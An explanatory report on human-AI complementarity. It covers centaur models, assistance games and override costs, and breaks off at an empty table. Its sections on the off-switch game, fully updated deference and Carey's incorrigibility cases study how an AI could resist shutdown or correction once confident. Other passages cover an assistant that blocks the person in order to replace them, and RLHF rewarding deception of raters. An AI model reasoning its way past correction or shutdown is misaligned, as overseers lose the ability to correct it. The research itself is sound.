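# Human-AI complementarity: what it means for an AI to complement a person rather than replace them

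## What is a centaur, and what can "complement" mean?

In research on artificial intelligence, a centaur is a person and an AI system acting together as one decision-maker, with the AI complementing the person. The word comes from chess. In 1998, the grandmaster Garry Kasparov played a match in León, Spain, in which both players consulted a chess program before choosing their moves. Competitors in later online tournaments of this kind called themselves centaurs, after the half-human, half-horse creature of Greek myth. Military planners and medical researchers have since borrowed the word, and its meaning has shifted.

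In *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022) define a centaur as a decision-maker that is part human and part AI, in which the AI's task is to complement the human. They write that to do this, the AI must be able to recognise the person's goals and constraints and have the means to help. Constraints include personal limits, such as a poor memory or weak self-control, as well as limits of time and information. A navigation program that registers that a driver is late but cannot change the route has no means to help. One that can change the route but assumes every driver wants the fastest road will choose badly for a driver who wants to go along the coast.

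Çelikok and colleagues add two design rules. The AI must be able to learn a model of how the person makes decisions, and their interaction must never remove any of the person's options. The second rule excludes, for example, a braking system that the driver cannot switch off, however many accidents it prevents. The pair looks like a single agent to outsiders, but the person always makes the final decision.

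Saghafian and Idan (2024), in *Effective Generative AI*, use the word differently, to mean a hybrid model that learns from human intuition. The human input changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, so they compare a centaur to a merger of two companies and ordinary human-machine collaboration to a partnership. One of their examples is a model that researchers built with the Mayo Clinic to lower the risk that transplant patients return to hospital. The centaur performed best, followed by the algorithm alone and then the human experts. Saghafian and Idan also attribute much of the success of large language models to training on human feedback, which in their view moves these models towards being centaurs. A centaur in this sense can make a decision with no person involved at the time, whereas the definition of Çelikok and colleagues requires a person with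 their own goals and the power to refuse.

In *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox*, the writer Cory Doctorow (2025) defines a centaur as a person assisted by a machine, and a reverse centaur as a machine that uses a person as its assistant. His example of the second is a freelancer whose summer reading guide, published by Hearst, listed books that did not exist. The freelancer had written almost all of a 64-page supplement, which Doctorow estimates would once have taken dozens of writers, editors and fact-checkers. Doctorow does not know whether anyone ordered him to use AI, but argues that nobody could have met the workload without it, so the freelancer's real job was to take the blame for the machine's mistakes. Doctorow contrasts this with his own use of AI to find a remark he wanted to quote from a podcast he could not identify. He ran 30 hours of audio through a transcription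 model, searched the text and checked the quotation against the recording. In both cases a person was there to check text produced by an AI, but the cases differed in who had decided how to use the AI and whether there was time to check.

### Some vocabulary

A *reward* is a number that measures how good a step or an outcome is for an agent, meaning whoever or whatever makes the decisions. A reward function gives such a number for every situation and action, and it is the usual way to express a goal mathematically. A *loss* is the same idea with the sign reversed, so it measures how bad things are, for instance by counting wrong answers. A *policy* is a rule that determines what the agent does in each situation. Anyone who watches a person for long enough can learn something about that person's policy, but they can't directly observe the reward function behind it.

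In this literature, a *belief* is the set of probabilities an agent gives to things it cannot observe directly. Two drivers with the same reward, getting home quickly, may still choose different roads because one believes the bridge is probably open and the other believes it is probably shut.

*Bounded rationality* means choosing sensibly given limited time, memory, information or self-control. Çelikok and colleagues draw on a branch of cognitive science which holds that people who seem irrational often act rationally given how they understand the task. This understanding, called the *subjective task model*, includes how a person thinks the world works, what they can observe, and how they weigh rewards now against rewards later. Çelikok and colleagues give the example of a person who would rather eat at a vegan restaurant than a doughnut shop, takes the road past the doughnut shop, confident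 they can resist, then gives in and regrets it. Someone who inferred the person's goals from this trip alone would conclude that they preferred doughnuts.

This report discusses two ways of dividing decisions between an AI and a person. In the first, the AI proposes an action and the person may *override* it by choosing a different one. The effort or attention this takes is the *override cost*. Doctorow's freelance writer could in principle have struck any title from the list, but with 64 pages to fill, the override cost was too high to do so for every doubtful title. A right to override protects nobody if using it takes too much effort or attention. In the second, *deferral*, either the AI or the person decides each case. For example, a screening program may clear the plainly healthy X-rays itself and pass the rest to a radiologist.

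### Four senses of "complement"

In most experiments the word refers to scores. *Performance complementarity* holds when the pair does better on a stated measure than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. With $L$ for the average loss over a set of cases:

$$L_{\text{pair}} < \min(L_{\text{person}},\, L_{\text{AI}})$$

Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, illustrate this with an imaginary set of 25 decisions. The AI alone gets 13 wrong, the person alone gets 15 wrong, and both fail on 5 of the cases. If the pair could always pick whichever answer was right, it would make only those 5 errors. Hemmer and colleagues suppose that it makes 9, which is fewer than the AI's 13, so the condition holds. The person's own answer corrects 3 of the AI's errors, and discussion corrects 3 more on cases that neither could solve alone, but the collaboration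 also gets 2 cases wrong that the AI would have got right. Deferral could not have solved the 3 cases that took discussion, because it leaves each case to either the person or the AI alone.

The pair in this example is still wrong in more than a third of its cases. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) argues more generally that an unskilled person and an inaccurate AI can satisfy the formula merely because they perform less badly together than either does alone. The formula also leaves out how much work the person had to do to get the improvement, and whether the errors fall mostly on one group of people. Applying it requires knowing the right answers, so it can't help a person who must decide whether to follow the AI before those are known.

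In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call the same condition human-AI synergy. In *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) describe teams that "outperform either humans alone or AI systems alone", which could be misread as requiring a team to beat only one of the two.

A weaker condition, *augmentation*, requires only that the person do better with the AI than without it, even if the AI alone would do better still.

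$$L_{\text{pair}} < L_{\text{person}}$$

Any pair that achieves performance complementarity also achieves augmentation, but the reverse is often untrue. Vaccaro and colleagues discuss experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that show both outcomes. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. The AI helped them considerably, but they would have scored higher by leaving the task to it. In classifying images of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%, which is performance complementarity.

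Augmentation can be easy to achieve. As *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out, a person whose AI is more accurate than they are can improve simply by always following its advice, and it is then unclear why the person is involved at all, unless law or ethics requires it. When it does, using the AI alone is not an option, so the useful comparison is between the person with the AI and the person without it.

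In a second sense of "complement", an AI complements a person when it supplies information that bears on the decision and that the person does not already have. More exactly, the best possible decision from the person's and the AI's information together must have a lower expected loss than the best possible decision from the person's information alone. Hemmer and colleagues give the example of a driving assistant that uses lidar, a laser sensor whose readings the driver cannot see. The person can also have information that the AI lacks. A radiologist, for instance, can talk to the patient, while a model that reads X-rays has only the image. Hemmer and colleagues distinguish such cases from differences in capability, where both have the same information and one makes better use of it. For example, an AI might notice a faint pattern in a scan that is already on the doctor's screen.

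This sense of "complement" describes what the pair could do, which may be more than it actually does. The driver may ignore the warning. The AI's information may also largely repeat what the person already knew, and when this *information overlap* is high, even very accurate advice adds little.

Economists use the word for an effect on the value of work. In their sense AI complements labour when more AI makes an extra hour of labour more productive. If $Y$ is output, $H$ is labour and $a$ is the amount of AI capital, the condition is

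$$\frac{\partial^2 Y}{\partial H\,\partial a} > 0$$

Whether more AI raises the value of an extra hour of work depends on the rest of the economy as well as on the AI. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), it does so exactly when $1/\sigma > s_K/\sigma_o$. Here $\sigma$ measures how easily AI can substitute for labour, $\sigma_o$ measures how easily ordinary capital can substitute for labour and AI combined, and $s_K$ is ordinary capital's share of output. If $s_K$ is one third and $\sigma_o$ is 1, more AI raises the value of an extra hour of work when $\sigma$ is below 3 and lowers it when $\sigma$ is above 3. So an AI that is a fairly good substitute for workers can still complement them in this sense.

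Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do, as a stethoscope does for a doctor or a laser level for a builder. Of the three AI tools they imagine for aircraft maintenance, one gives such complete instructions that "any kid with a screwdriver" can follow them. Another helps trained technicians by suggesting which tests to run and drawing on a large stock of past cases, and it is of little use to someone without the training. The first tool is a very strong case of augmentation, since the kid does far better with it than without, but it also makes a certified mechanic's years of training worth less.

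The economist Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, finds a tension in the definition. Expertise commands a price partly because it is scarce, and a tool that expands many workers' capabilities tends to make their expertise less scarce. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that the definition is demanding, and they count only one of their five types of technology, the type that creates new tasks for people, as unambiguously pro-worker. Gans shows, without refuting them, that making a worker better at the job is different from making the worker's skill more valuable, which depends on how many other people have the tool.

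The remaining sense is the one in the definition of a centaur, and it concerns what the AI is trying to achieve. An AI has a *human-relative objective* when its objective comes from the goals and limits of the person it helps, and not from a fixed task score. Write $R_{\text{person}}$ for the reward function that expresses the person's goals and $\pi_{\text{person}}$ for the policy the person really follows, mistakes and overrides included. The AI then looks for the policy of its own that does best by the person's reward:

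$$\max_{\pi_{\text{AI}}}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R_{\text{person}}(s_t, a_t)\;\Big|\;\pi_{\text{AI}},\, \pi_{\text{person}}\Big]$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$ and $a_t$ the action that the pair carries out. The person enters this formula twice, once as the judge of what counts as good and once as a fact that the AI has to plan around. A driver who will certainly override a long detour gains nothing from an AI that keeps proposing it. Nothing in the formula compares the pair with the AI alone. Nor does it promise success, since an AI can have this objective and pursue it badly, for instance because it has misread what the person wants.

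### Where the senses come apart

Suppose a history teacher marks 100 practice essays with the help of an AI, and the school counts how many of the marks differ from the examination board's. The teacher alone gets 30 wrong, the AI alone gets 20 wrong, and together they get 12 wrong, which is performance complementarity. The AI also supplies information the teacher lacked, because its training set included thousands of essays that the board had already marked. But the teacher hardly cares about matching the board's marks. The teacher set the essays so that the pupils would learn to build an argument, and they learn from the comments in the margin. The AI flags every essay near a grade boundary, so the teacher spends the evening settling those marks and cuts the comments to a line each.

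For example, a retired man whose memory has begun to fail wants to keep running his own household accounts. He mishandles 12 of every 100 bills on his own, and an AI with full control of the account would mishandle 1. He chooses to pay the bills himself, and the AI prompts him to check a payment only when it looks like a duplicate or a fraud. Together they mishandle 4. Measured by errors, this is augmentation without performance complementarity, because the pair does better than the man alone but worse than the AI alone. A researcher comparing only error rates would recommend handing over the account. But the AI is helping in the way he wants, by compensating for his memory while leaving him in charge, which he values.

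A defender of the performance measure can answer that both examples use the wrong loss. The formula works with any measure, and Ferrario and colleagues note that it can use utilities or payoffs as easily as prediction errors. If the man's loss includes a penalty $w$ for every bill that somebody else handles for him, the AI alone scores $1 + 100w$, while the pair still scores 4. When $w$ is more than 0.03, the pair beats both the man and the AI, so there is performance complementarity again. When $w$ is less than that, he would be better off leaving the account to the AI.

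The answer is correct, and it removes the contradiction between the two verdicts. It also makes the result depend entirely on $w$, which isn't in any record of bills paid and which the man might find hard to state.

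## Why define the AI's objective by the person's goals?

The retired man who pays his own bills puts some value $w$ on handling each one himself. An engineer who trains an AI only to minimise mishandled bills has in effect set $w$ to zero. If the AI has a human-relative objective instead, $w$ is unknown and the AI has to learn it from the man.

The argument for defining the AI's objective by the person's goals has three premises. First, the person knows things about what makes an outcome good that no task score measures. Second, the value of an AI's action depends on what the person will do next. Third, an AI that is unsure of the goal has a reason to ask about it and to accept correction.

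### Testing the premises

People's knowledge of their own goals matters most when the outcome depends on taste or on how someone wants to live, as with the bills. It matters much less when a radiologist looks for a tumour, because the patient, the doctor and the hospital all want the right answer, and a count of right answers captures nearly all of what they want. An engineer can also add what the score leaves out to its next version, but only if they thought of it and managed to measure it before people started using the AI.

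To make chat assistants do what people want, developers usually train them on people's ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate answers, and the developers train the model to produce answers that would rate highly. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue in *AssistanceZero* that this method has two faults. Raters may approve an unhelpful answer because it misleads them, so the training can reward deception. Raters also judge one answer at a time, so the training does little to encourage clarifying questions, whose benefit comes later.

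The person's next move matters for the diner who gives in to doughnuts and regrets it. Çelikok and colleagues imagine this diner asking an AI to drive to the nearest vegan restaurant. The shortest road passes the doughnut shop, where the diner will take the wheel and stop. A road two steps longer avoids the shop, and the diner may allow it because saving two steps isn't worth the trouble of overriding the AI. An AI that considers only length will choose the shorter road and fail to reach the restaurant.

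This shows that a helpful AI has to predict the person, but an AI with its own goal has to do that too. A doughnut chain, for example, could use the same prediction to plan a road past its shop. The prediction helps the diner only if the AI is also trying to get the diner what they want.

The claim about asking can be put in numbers. Suppose a person wants one of two things, A or B, and the AI can help with only one. The right help is worth 10 to the person and the wrong help −10. A question costs 1, for the time it takes, and the person answers it correctly. If the AI gives probability $p$ to the likelier goal, then

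$$\text{act now: } 10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10, \qquad \text{ask first: } 10 - 1 = 9$$

At 60% confidence, acting is worth 2 and asking is worth 9, so the AI asks. Above 95% confidence, acting is worth more than asking ($20p - 10 > 9$), so the AI stops asking. It needs no separate rule about when to ask, as long as it has the same payoff as the person. An AI that earned a fixed reward for each finished job, whichever job it was, would never ask, because the answer couldn't raise its reward.

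### Hidden goals and shared rewards

Fern and colleagues gave this situation a formal model in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2014). They called it a hidden-goal MDP. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of a task that unfolds in steps, with a set of situations, a set of actions, the chances that an action leads from one situation to another, and a reward. In the hidden-goal version the AI sees the situation and what the person does, but not the person's goal. It begins with a probability for each goal $g$ and revises it after each action $a$ by Bayes' rule:

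$$P(g \mid a) \propto P(g)\,\pi_{\text{person}}(a \mid g)$$

In one test by Fern and colleagues, the AI tried to predict which folder a desktop computer user was heading for and shorten the path to it, which saved users a good deal of effort. They also proved that finding the best policy for the AI is PSPACE-complete, so in practice no known method can find it exactly except in small problems.

In this model the person follows a fixed rule and does not adapt to having an assistant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues changed that in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which describes what researchers now call an assistance game. The person and the AI are two players who receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter $\theta$, which stands for the person's goal and which only the person observes, although both players know how likely each value of $\theta$ was at the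 start. A solution is a pair of policies that achieves

$$\max_{\pi_{\text{person}},\,\pi_{\text{AI}}}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t^{\text{person}}, a_t^{\text{AI}}; \theta)\Big]$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Since both players gain when the AI understands $\theta$, the person has a reason to teach and the AI has a reason to learn, though neither word appears in the objective. A cook with a new kitchen assistant might take out the rice first, before the onions that go into every dish, so that the assistant can tell early what the meal will be.

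*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2017) applies the same reasoning to shutdown. An AI can act, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait, which lets the person switch it off. Suppose switching off is worth 0 and the other numbers are the same as in the example above. If the person always uses the switch correctly, then at 60% confidence waiting is worth $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$ and acting straight away is worth 2, so the AI does better by leaving the switch in working order.

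People make mistakes with switches, however. Suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, stopping good help or letting bad help through. Waiting is then worth $10p - 10e$, and it beats acting only when

$$1 - p > e$$

So the AI has a reason to leave the switch alone only when it is more likely to be wrong about the goal than the person is to misuse the switch. If the AI is right about the goal with probability $p = 0.96$ and the person misuses the switch with probability $e = 0.05$, waiting is worth 9.1 and acting is worth 9.2.

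### Assistance games in practice

Until recently researchers had solved assistance games only in very small settings, most with around ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues studied a larger one in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with cubes. Only the person sees the plan of the house, which is one of more than $10^{400}$ possible plans. Both the person and the AI gain a point when either of them places or removes a cube correctly, and both lose a point when either does so incorrectly.

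PPO, a standard learning algorithm, could easily build a house when it had the plan. As an assistant without the plan, it learned to do almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points. Laidlaw and colleagues then made a small change to the shared reward, so that the assistant was rewarded only for its own cubes. It built slightly more, but they warn that an assistant trained this way may have an incentive to stop the person from acting so that it can take those actions itself, replacing the person rather than helping.

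In Laidlaw and colleagues' own algorithm, AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts the person's plan and next moves. A search procedure adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero then uses these predictions to try out sequences of actions before choosing one. They first tested it with a simulated builder based on recordings of five people. The builder needed 245 actions alone and 179 with the AI, which built about a quarter of the house. With another assistant, trained to imitate an expert human helper, the builder still needed 241.

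Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed by how it responded to correction. After a player broke one or two wrong cubes, it would break other wrong ones too.

This is good evidence that an AI can help with a goal it has to infer, but the game suits the argument unusually well. The players had an exact plan in front of them, the plan never changed, and each cube was either right or wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test against full RLHF, which they thought would be hard to apply to the game. They also sketch how to train a language model this way. Chat messages would be the moves, one model would simulate a person with a task, and another would judge at the end whether the task was done. Because the judge would be given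 the task, an assistant that only fooled the simulated person would still score badly.

### Helping without guessing the goal

An AI that guesses wrong gets in the way, and some researchers would rather it did not guess. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Myers and colleagues train an AI to increase the person's *empowerment*, meaning how much the person's actions influence what happens later. The measure is the mutual information between the person's action and a later situation:

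$$I(a^{\text{person}};\, s_{\text{later}} \mid s_{\text{now}})$$

If a person can press either of two buttons and both open the same door, empowerment is zero. If each button opens a different door and the person is equally likely to press either, empowerment is one bit. With four buttons and four doors, it is two bits. An AI that unlocks doors raises this number without having to infer which room the person wants. Myers and colleagues report that their method beat earlier ones on artificial test tasks and also worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

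But empowerment measures what a person can bring about, regardless of what it is worth to them. By this measure, the retired man has more control if he can empty his account by accident than if an AI catches the duplicate payment. Finishing a job also tends to close off options, since a house is harder to turn into a different one once its roof is on.

In the two-goal example, suppose the AI can do groundwork that is worth 5 whichever goal the person has. If the AI is 60% confident in its guess about the goal, the groundwork beats acting on that guess, which is worth 2, but asking is worth 9. Keeping options open in this way makes most sense when the AI has little idea of the goal and the person cannot easily explain it, for instance because they have not decided yet.

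### Once the AI has learned the goal

An AI that asks good questions will get answers, and then it needs the person less. In the example, this happens at 95%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the general difficulty the problem of *fully updated deference*. The AI defers to the person because the person has information that it lacks. Once it has learned all it can from them, it expects no further benefit from deferring, and it will resist a correction that seems to make the outcome worse.

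This can happen even when the AI is uncertain. Suppose it is 60% sure and expects that another answer would tell it nothing new. Asking is then worth $2 - 1 = 1$ and acting is worth 2, so it acts, even though it estimates a 40% chance of being wrong. Uncertainty makes an AI ask only when it thinks the person can reduce that uncertainty.

A person loses nothing when the AI stops asking, provided the AI's confidence is accurate. At 96% confidence, acting is worth 9.2 and asking is worth 9, so the person is slightly better off if the AI acts. But if the AI is 96% confident and right only 70% of the time, acting is worth 4, and the person would have been much better off if the AI had asked. The AI still calculates 9.2, so it has no reason to look for the error.

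A programmer can build such errors into the AI. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), Carey constructed cases in which a programmer's mistake about the possible rewards removes the AI's incentive to obey a shutdown command. If the person wants C but the AI's list of possible rewards contains only A and B, everything the person does will only shift the AI's probability between A and B.

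Even with the right goal on the list, a person may be unable to get through. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot who take turns building one of two shapes from blocks. Two blocks already stand one on top of the other. For the shape the person wants, the next block has to go at the side. For the other shape it can go at the side or on top. The robot assumes that the person moves as they would if they were working alone, so a block at the side has probability 1 under the wanted shape and 1/2 under the other. If the robot started with probability $b$ for the wanted shape, then after seeing a block at the side it has

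$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

With $b = 0.3$ this comes to about 0.46, so the robot still assigns the other shape a higher probability and completes it. A block on top would have misled it further. Whenever $b$ is below one third, no move by the person can prevent the wrong shape.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac address this with a robot that assumes the person is also choosing moves to signal their goal. Someone who wanted the other shape would put the block on top, the clearest signal for it, so when the person puts the block at the side, the robot infers the shape they actually want. They prove that in a certain class of games the person can then convey any goal on the list in one move, whatever the robot believed at first. Other researchers worry that such a robot will misread people who are not trying to signal anything. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that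 it still responds more to the person's actions than a robot that takes every move literally does. The robot still cannot infer a goal that is missing from the list.

Another reply is to keep the AI from becoming too sure. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, who also worked on the off-switch game, proposes that machines should always remain uncertain about what people want. Caution about bad outcomes helps. If the penalty for the wrong help is 1,000 instead of 10, the AI in the example keeps asking until it is 99.9% confident. Lowering the penalty for asking also raises this threshold. But an AI with a badly mistaken list can still pass it.

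People's goals also change, which gives an AI new reasons to ask. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a repeated version of the game in which the person's private goal can change every round. It gives efficient methods for both players to learn to do nearly as well as a fixed fraction of what the best joint policy in hindsight would have achieved. An AI in this game cannot assume that an answer from an earlier round still holds. If it learns to predict the changes, though, its confidence can rise past the threshold again.

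These replies make the objection less urgent but don't remove it. An objective based on the person's goals gives an AI a good reason to listen to the person while it is learning those goals. Ensuring that the person keeps the final say after that requires a separate safeguard, such as Çelikok and colleagues' rule that the interaction must never take an option away from the person.

### When people disagree about the goal

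The models so far assume that there is one person and that this person knows what they want. Neither assumption held in September 2026, during a public dispute between mathematicians and AI companies. *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* (Howlett) reports that OpenAI announced it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems and among the most famous open questions in mathematics. Three days later, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in the field, including himself, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*.

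The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems. They object to companies using those problems as a benchmark, because solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, which is understanding. The proxy worked well for a long time because nobody could solve a famous problem without new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until they were fit for a textbook. Students also learned by working on problems. If an AI produces the proof by itself, the problem counts as solved and none of this has to happen, which is the history teacher's complaint about the essay marks applied to a whole profession.

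Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, gives a good example of what the medallists mean. At about eleven he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. He failed, but he discovered what happens when one takes repeated differences of powers, and this helped him understand the subject much better when he later met it in class. Gowers is also a Fields medallist, but he declined to sign. He thinks some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, while for others it is the reverse, and he does not want to tell either group that their temperament is wrong.

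The companies also appeal to what people want. OpenAI reported in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that its new model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, and that the company was discussing how best to help the field prepare. When it released a large set of results in October, it argued in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that testing internal models on mathematics speeds up the development of tools for scientists. It also promised to fund workshops and conferences on understanding the major results.

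In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding has changed many times. Mathematicians already build on theorems they have not fully understood, and he thinks they can build on machine-checked proofs in the same way.

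In the other response that Proofs and Prompts published, M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists about what mathematics is for and points out that universities have spent decades counting papers and citations. An AI that inferred the profession's goal from what the profession rewards might well conclude that mathematicians want results.

One way to learn people's goals is to ask them. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), which OpenAI consults, surveyed mathematicians and received more than 600 replies. The recommendations in its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) include reporting how many problems of similar difficulty the models failed to solve, and paying for the work of understanding while letting mathematicians direct it. The group's first request, though, was that companies stop testing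 advanced problems on proprietary models altogether. OpenAI published statistics on attempted problems and pledged money, but defended the testing as important. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) replied that mathematicians had not asked for the work and rejected the idea that the release advanced their subject.

In an assistance game, OpenAI would have had a reason to accept the whole answer, because both sides would share one reward. But a company has its own commercial aims, as Doğan remarks, and it can consult people sincerely and still follow only the advice that fits those aims. The argument for accepting correction applies to an AI that really has the person's goal as its objective, not to the company that decides which problems the AI works on.

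Even a company with no aims of its own would have to decide whose wishes to follow. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that serves several people with different goals and tries to maximise the sum of their payoffs. The paper points out that impossibility theorems from voting theory apply, and that people may gain by misleading the robot. If one mathematician values a quick proof at 6 and another values waiting at 4, the robot would choose the quick proof, but the second mathematician can reverse this by behaving as if waiting were worth 7. The paper explores how far people are deterred from this by the payoff they lose when they act against their own preferences.

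The sum also depends on which people it includes. Doğan counted more than 7,200 signatures on the medallists' declaration within five days. An engineer who only needs to know whether a theorem is true also has a stake, but may never have heard of the declaration.

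## How can an AI help a person who is free to overrule it?

An AI that is never allowed to take away a person's options can only propose what to do next. For example, it cannot stop a driver from turning off at a doughnut shop. A good proposal is useless if the person rejects it, so in the centaur model of Çelikok and colleagues, the AI tries to work out which helpful actions a particular person will accept.

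### How the model works

The model divides a task into steps. At each step:

1. The AI proposes an action.
2. The person sees it and either does nothing, which lets it go ahead, or overrides it with another action and pays the override cost.
3. One action takes effect, either the AI's or the person's.
4. The AI uses the response to revise its estimate of what the person is like.

The override cost reflects the person's reason for using an AI at all. For example, someone who lets a car drive itself would rather not drive. A person with a very low override cost will reject any proposal they disagree with even slightly. A person with a very high override cost will accept almost anything, which Çelikok and colleagues call over-reliance. The person may also ignore the AI and override it at every step.

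The designer can also reward or penalise the AI for being overridden. In a car, it makes sense to penalise the AI for each override, so that it avoids forcing the driver to take control. Çelikok and colleagues suggest that a designer might instead reward an autopilot for safely provoking an override when the pilot's attention is drifting.

The person and the AI each work from their own subjective task model, so they may disagree about what to do even if both reason well. Both models approximate the *objective task model*, the correct description of the task, which usually nobody has, not even the AI's designer.

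On the trip to the vegan restaurant, the person and the AI have the same map and agree on how much each meal is worth. They differ only in how they weigh rewards over time. In other tasks, they may disagree about how likely an action is to fail or, when neither can see everything, about what situation they are in.

### The override rule

Write $Q(a)$ for the value the person expects if action $a$ happens now and everything afterwards goes the way they think best. Let $V$ be the value of their own best action and $c$ the override cost. Letting the AI's action go ahead is worth $Q(a_{\text{AI}})$ to the person, and overriding it is worth $V - c$. So the person overrides exactly when

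$$V - Q(a_{\text{AI}}) > c$$

Suppose the person values their own best action at 1.00 and the AI's proposal at 0.85. If overriding the AI reduces the value of their action by 0.21, they let the proposal go ahead, because 0.79 is less than 0.85. If it reduces the value by only 0.10, they override, because 0.90 is more than 0.85. All these values are the person's own estimates, so they will override even an excellent proposal if it looks bad enough to them.

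The rule assumes that the person expects the AI to agree with them from the next step on, so that they will never need to override it again. Çelikok and colleagues call such a person *machine-optimistic*. Under this assumption, the person doesn't have to predict an AI that is itself predicting them. Çelikok and colleagues defend the assumption by citing psychological research on how common optimism is, and they present it as one of many possible models of a person.

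A machine-optimistic person never overrides the AI in order to teach it, because they think it is about to agree with them anyway. This can leave them worse off. Suppose the AI plans ten actions in a row, each of which looks 0.15 worse to the person than their own choice, and overriding any one of them would set the person back 0.21. The person accepts all ten and gives up 1.5 in total, even if one early override would have taught the AI to change course.

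### Planning around an unknown person

If the AI knew the person's task model and override cost, it could predict every override. It could then treat the person as a fixed part of the environment and plan with ordinary methods. In practice the AI knows neither, so it assigns probabilities to the possible task models and override costs, and updates those probabilities after each of the person's responses.

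Mathematically, this problem is a Bayes-adaptive partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In a POMDP, the agent cannot see the whole situation. In the Bayes-adaptive version, it is also unsure of the rules by which situations change, and it considers what each action might teach it about them. Here, those rules include how the person will respond.

For example, suppose the straight road to the restaurant is worth 10 if the driver lets the AI finish and 0 if the driver takes the wheel. A detour is worth 8, and any driver would accept it. The AI thinks there is a 50% chance that this driver will allow the straight road. For a single trip the detour is better, at 8 against 5. Over $N$ trips, the AI can try the straight road once and then use whichever road it has learned is best:

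$$\text{try the straight road first: } 5 + 9(N-1), \qquad \text{always take the detour: } 8N$$

With more than four trips ahead, trying the straight road is worth the risk of an override.

There are infinitely many possible people, but the AI only needs to distinguish those who would override different proposals. In the driving experiment, Çelikok and colleagues sampled 2,000 combinations of impatience and override cost, and worked out beforehand how a driver with each combination would respond. The AI then gave less weight to combinations that did not fit the actual driver's behaviour.

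### Why the driver changes their mind near the shop

Discounting means counting a reward for less the later it comes. AI systems usually discount exponentially, so that a reward $t$ steps away counts for $\lambda^t$ of its full value, where $\lambda$ is a little below 1. Çelikok and colleagues cite studies of people whose choices fit *hyperbolic* discounting, in which the reward counts for

$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma t}$$

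of its full value. A larger $\gamma$ means more impatience. (This $\gamma$ is different from the discount factor in the assistance game.)

With exponential discounting, a wait of three steps reduces a reward's value by the same proportion whenever it happens, while hyperbolic discounting reduces it much more if the wait is soon. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives the example of someone who would pay more to avoid a delay from today to tomorrow than to avoid a one-day delay a year from now.

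Suppose $\gamma = 2$, a doughnut is worth 6, and a vegan meal that comes three steps later is worth 10. Eight steps before the doughnut shop, the driver values them at

$$\text{doughnut: } \frac{6}{1 + 2\cdot 8} \approx 0.35, \qquad \text{vegan meal: } \frac{10}{1 + 2\cdot 11} \approx 0.43$$

and at the shop door at

$$\text{doughnut: } 6, \qquad \text{vegan meal: } \frac{10}{1 + 2\cdot 3} \approx 1.43$$

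The driver sets out fully intending to eat at the vegan restaurant. The two values become equal four steps from the shop, and from there on the driver wants the doughnut. An exponential discounter with $\lambda = 0.95$ would prefer the vegan meal all the way, because the three-step wait reduces its value only from 10 to about 8.6, compared with 6 for the doughnut.

Because of this reversal, the AI's timing matters. If it tries to drive past the shop door, the driver sees a loss of $6 - 1.43 = 4.57$ and will override unless the override cost is at least that large. If the AI instead proposes a detour eight steps earlier that delays the vegan meal by two steps, the driver still wants that meal, and its value falls only from 0.43 to 0.37. An override cost of 0.07 is then enough for the driver to accept.

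### The driving experiment

Çelikok and colleagues tested this in a small simulated town they call Food Truck. The simulated driver was very impatient, with $\gamma = 7.5$, and the AI knew neither this nor the override cost. The vegan restaurant gave −10 points on entry and +20 one step later, so its benefit came late. What happened depended on the override cost:

| Override cost | Driving past the doughnut shop | Taking the detour | Where the trip ends |
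|---|---|---|---|
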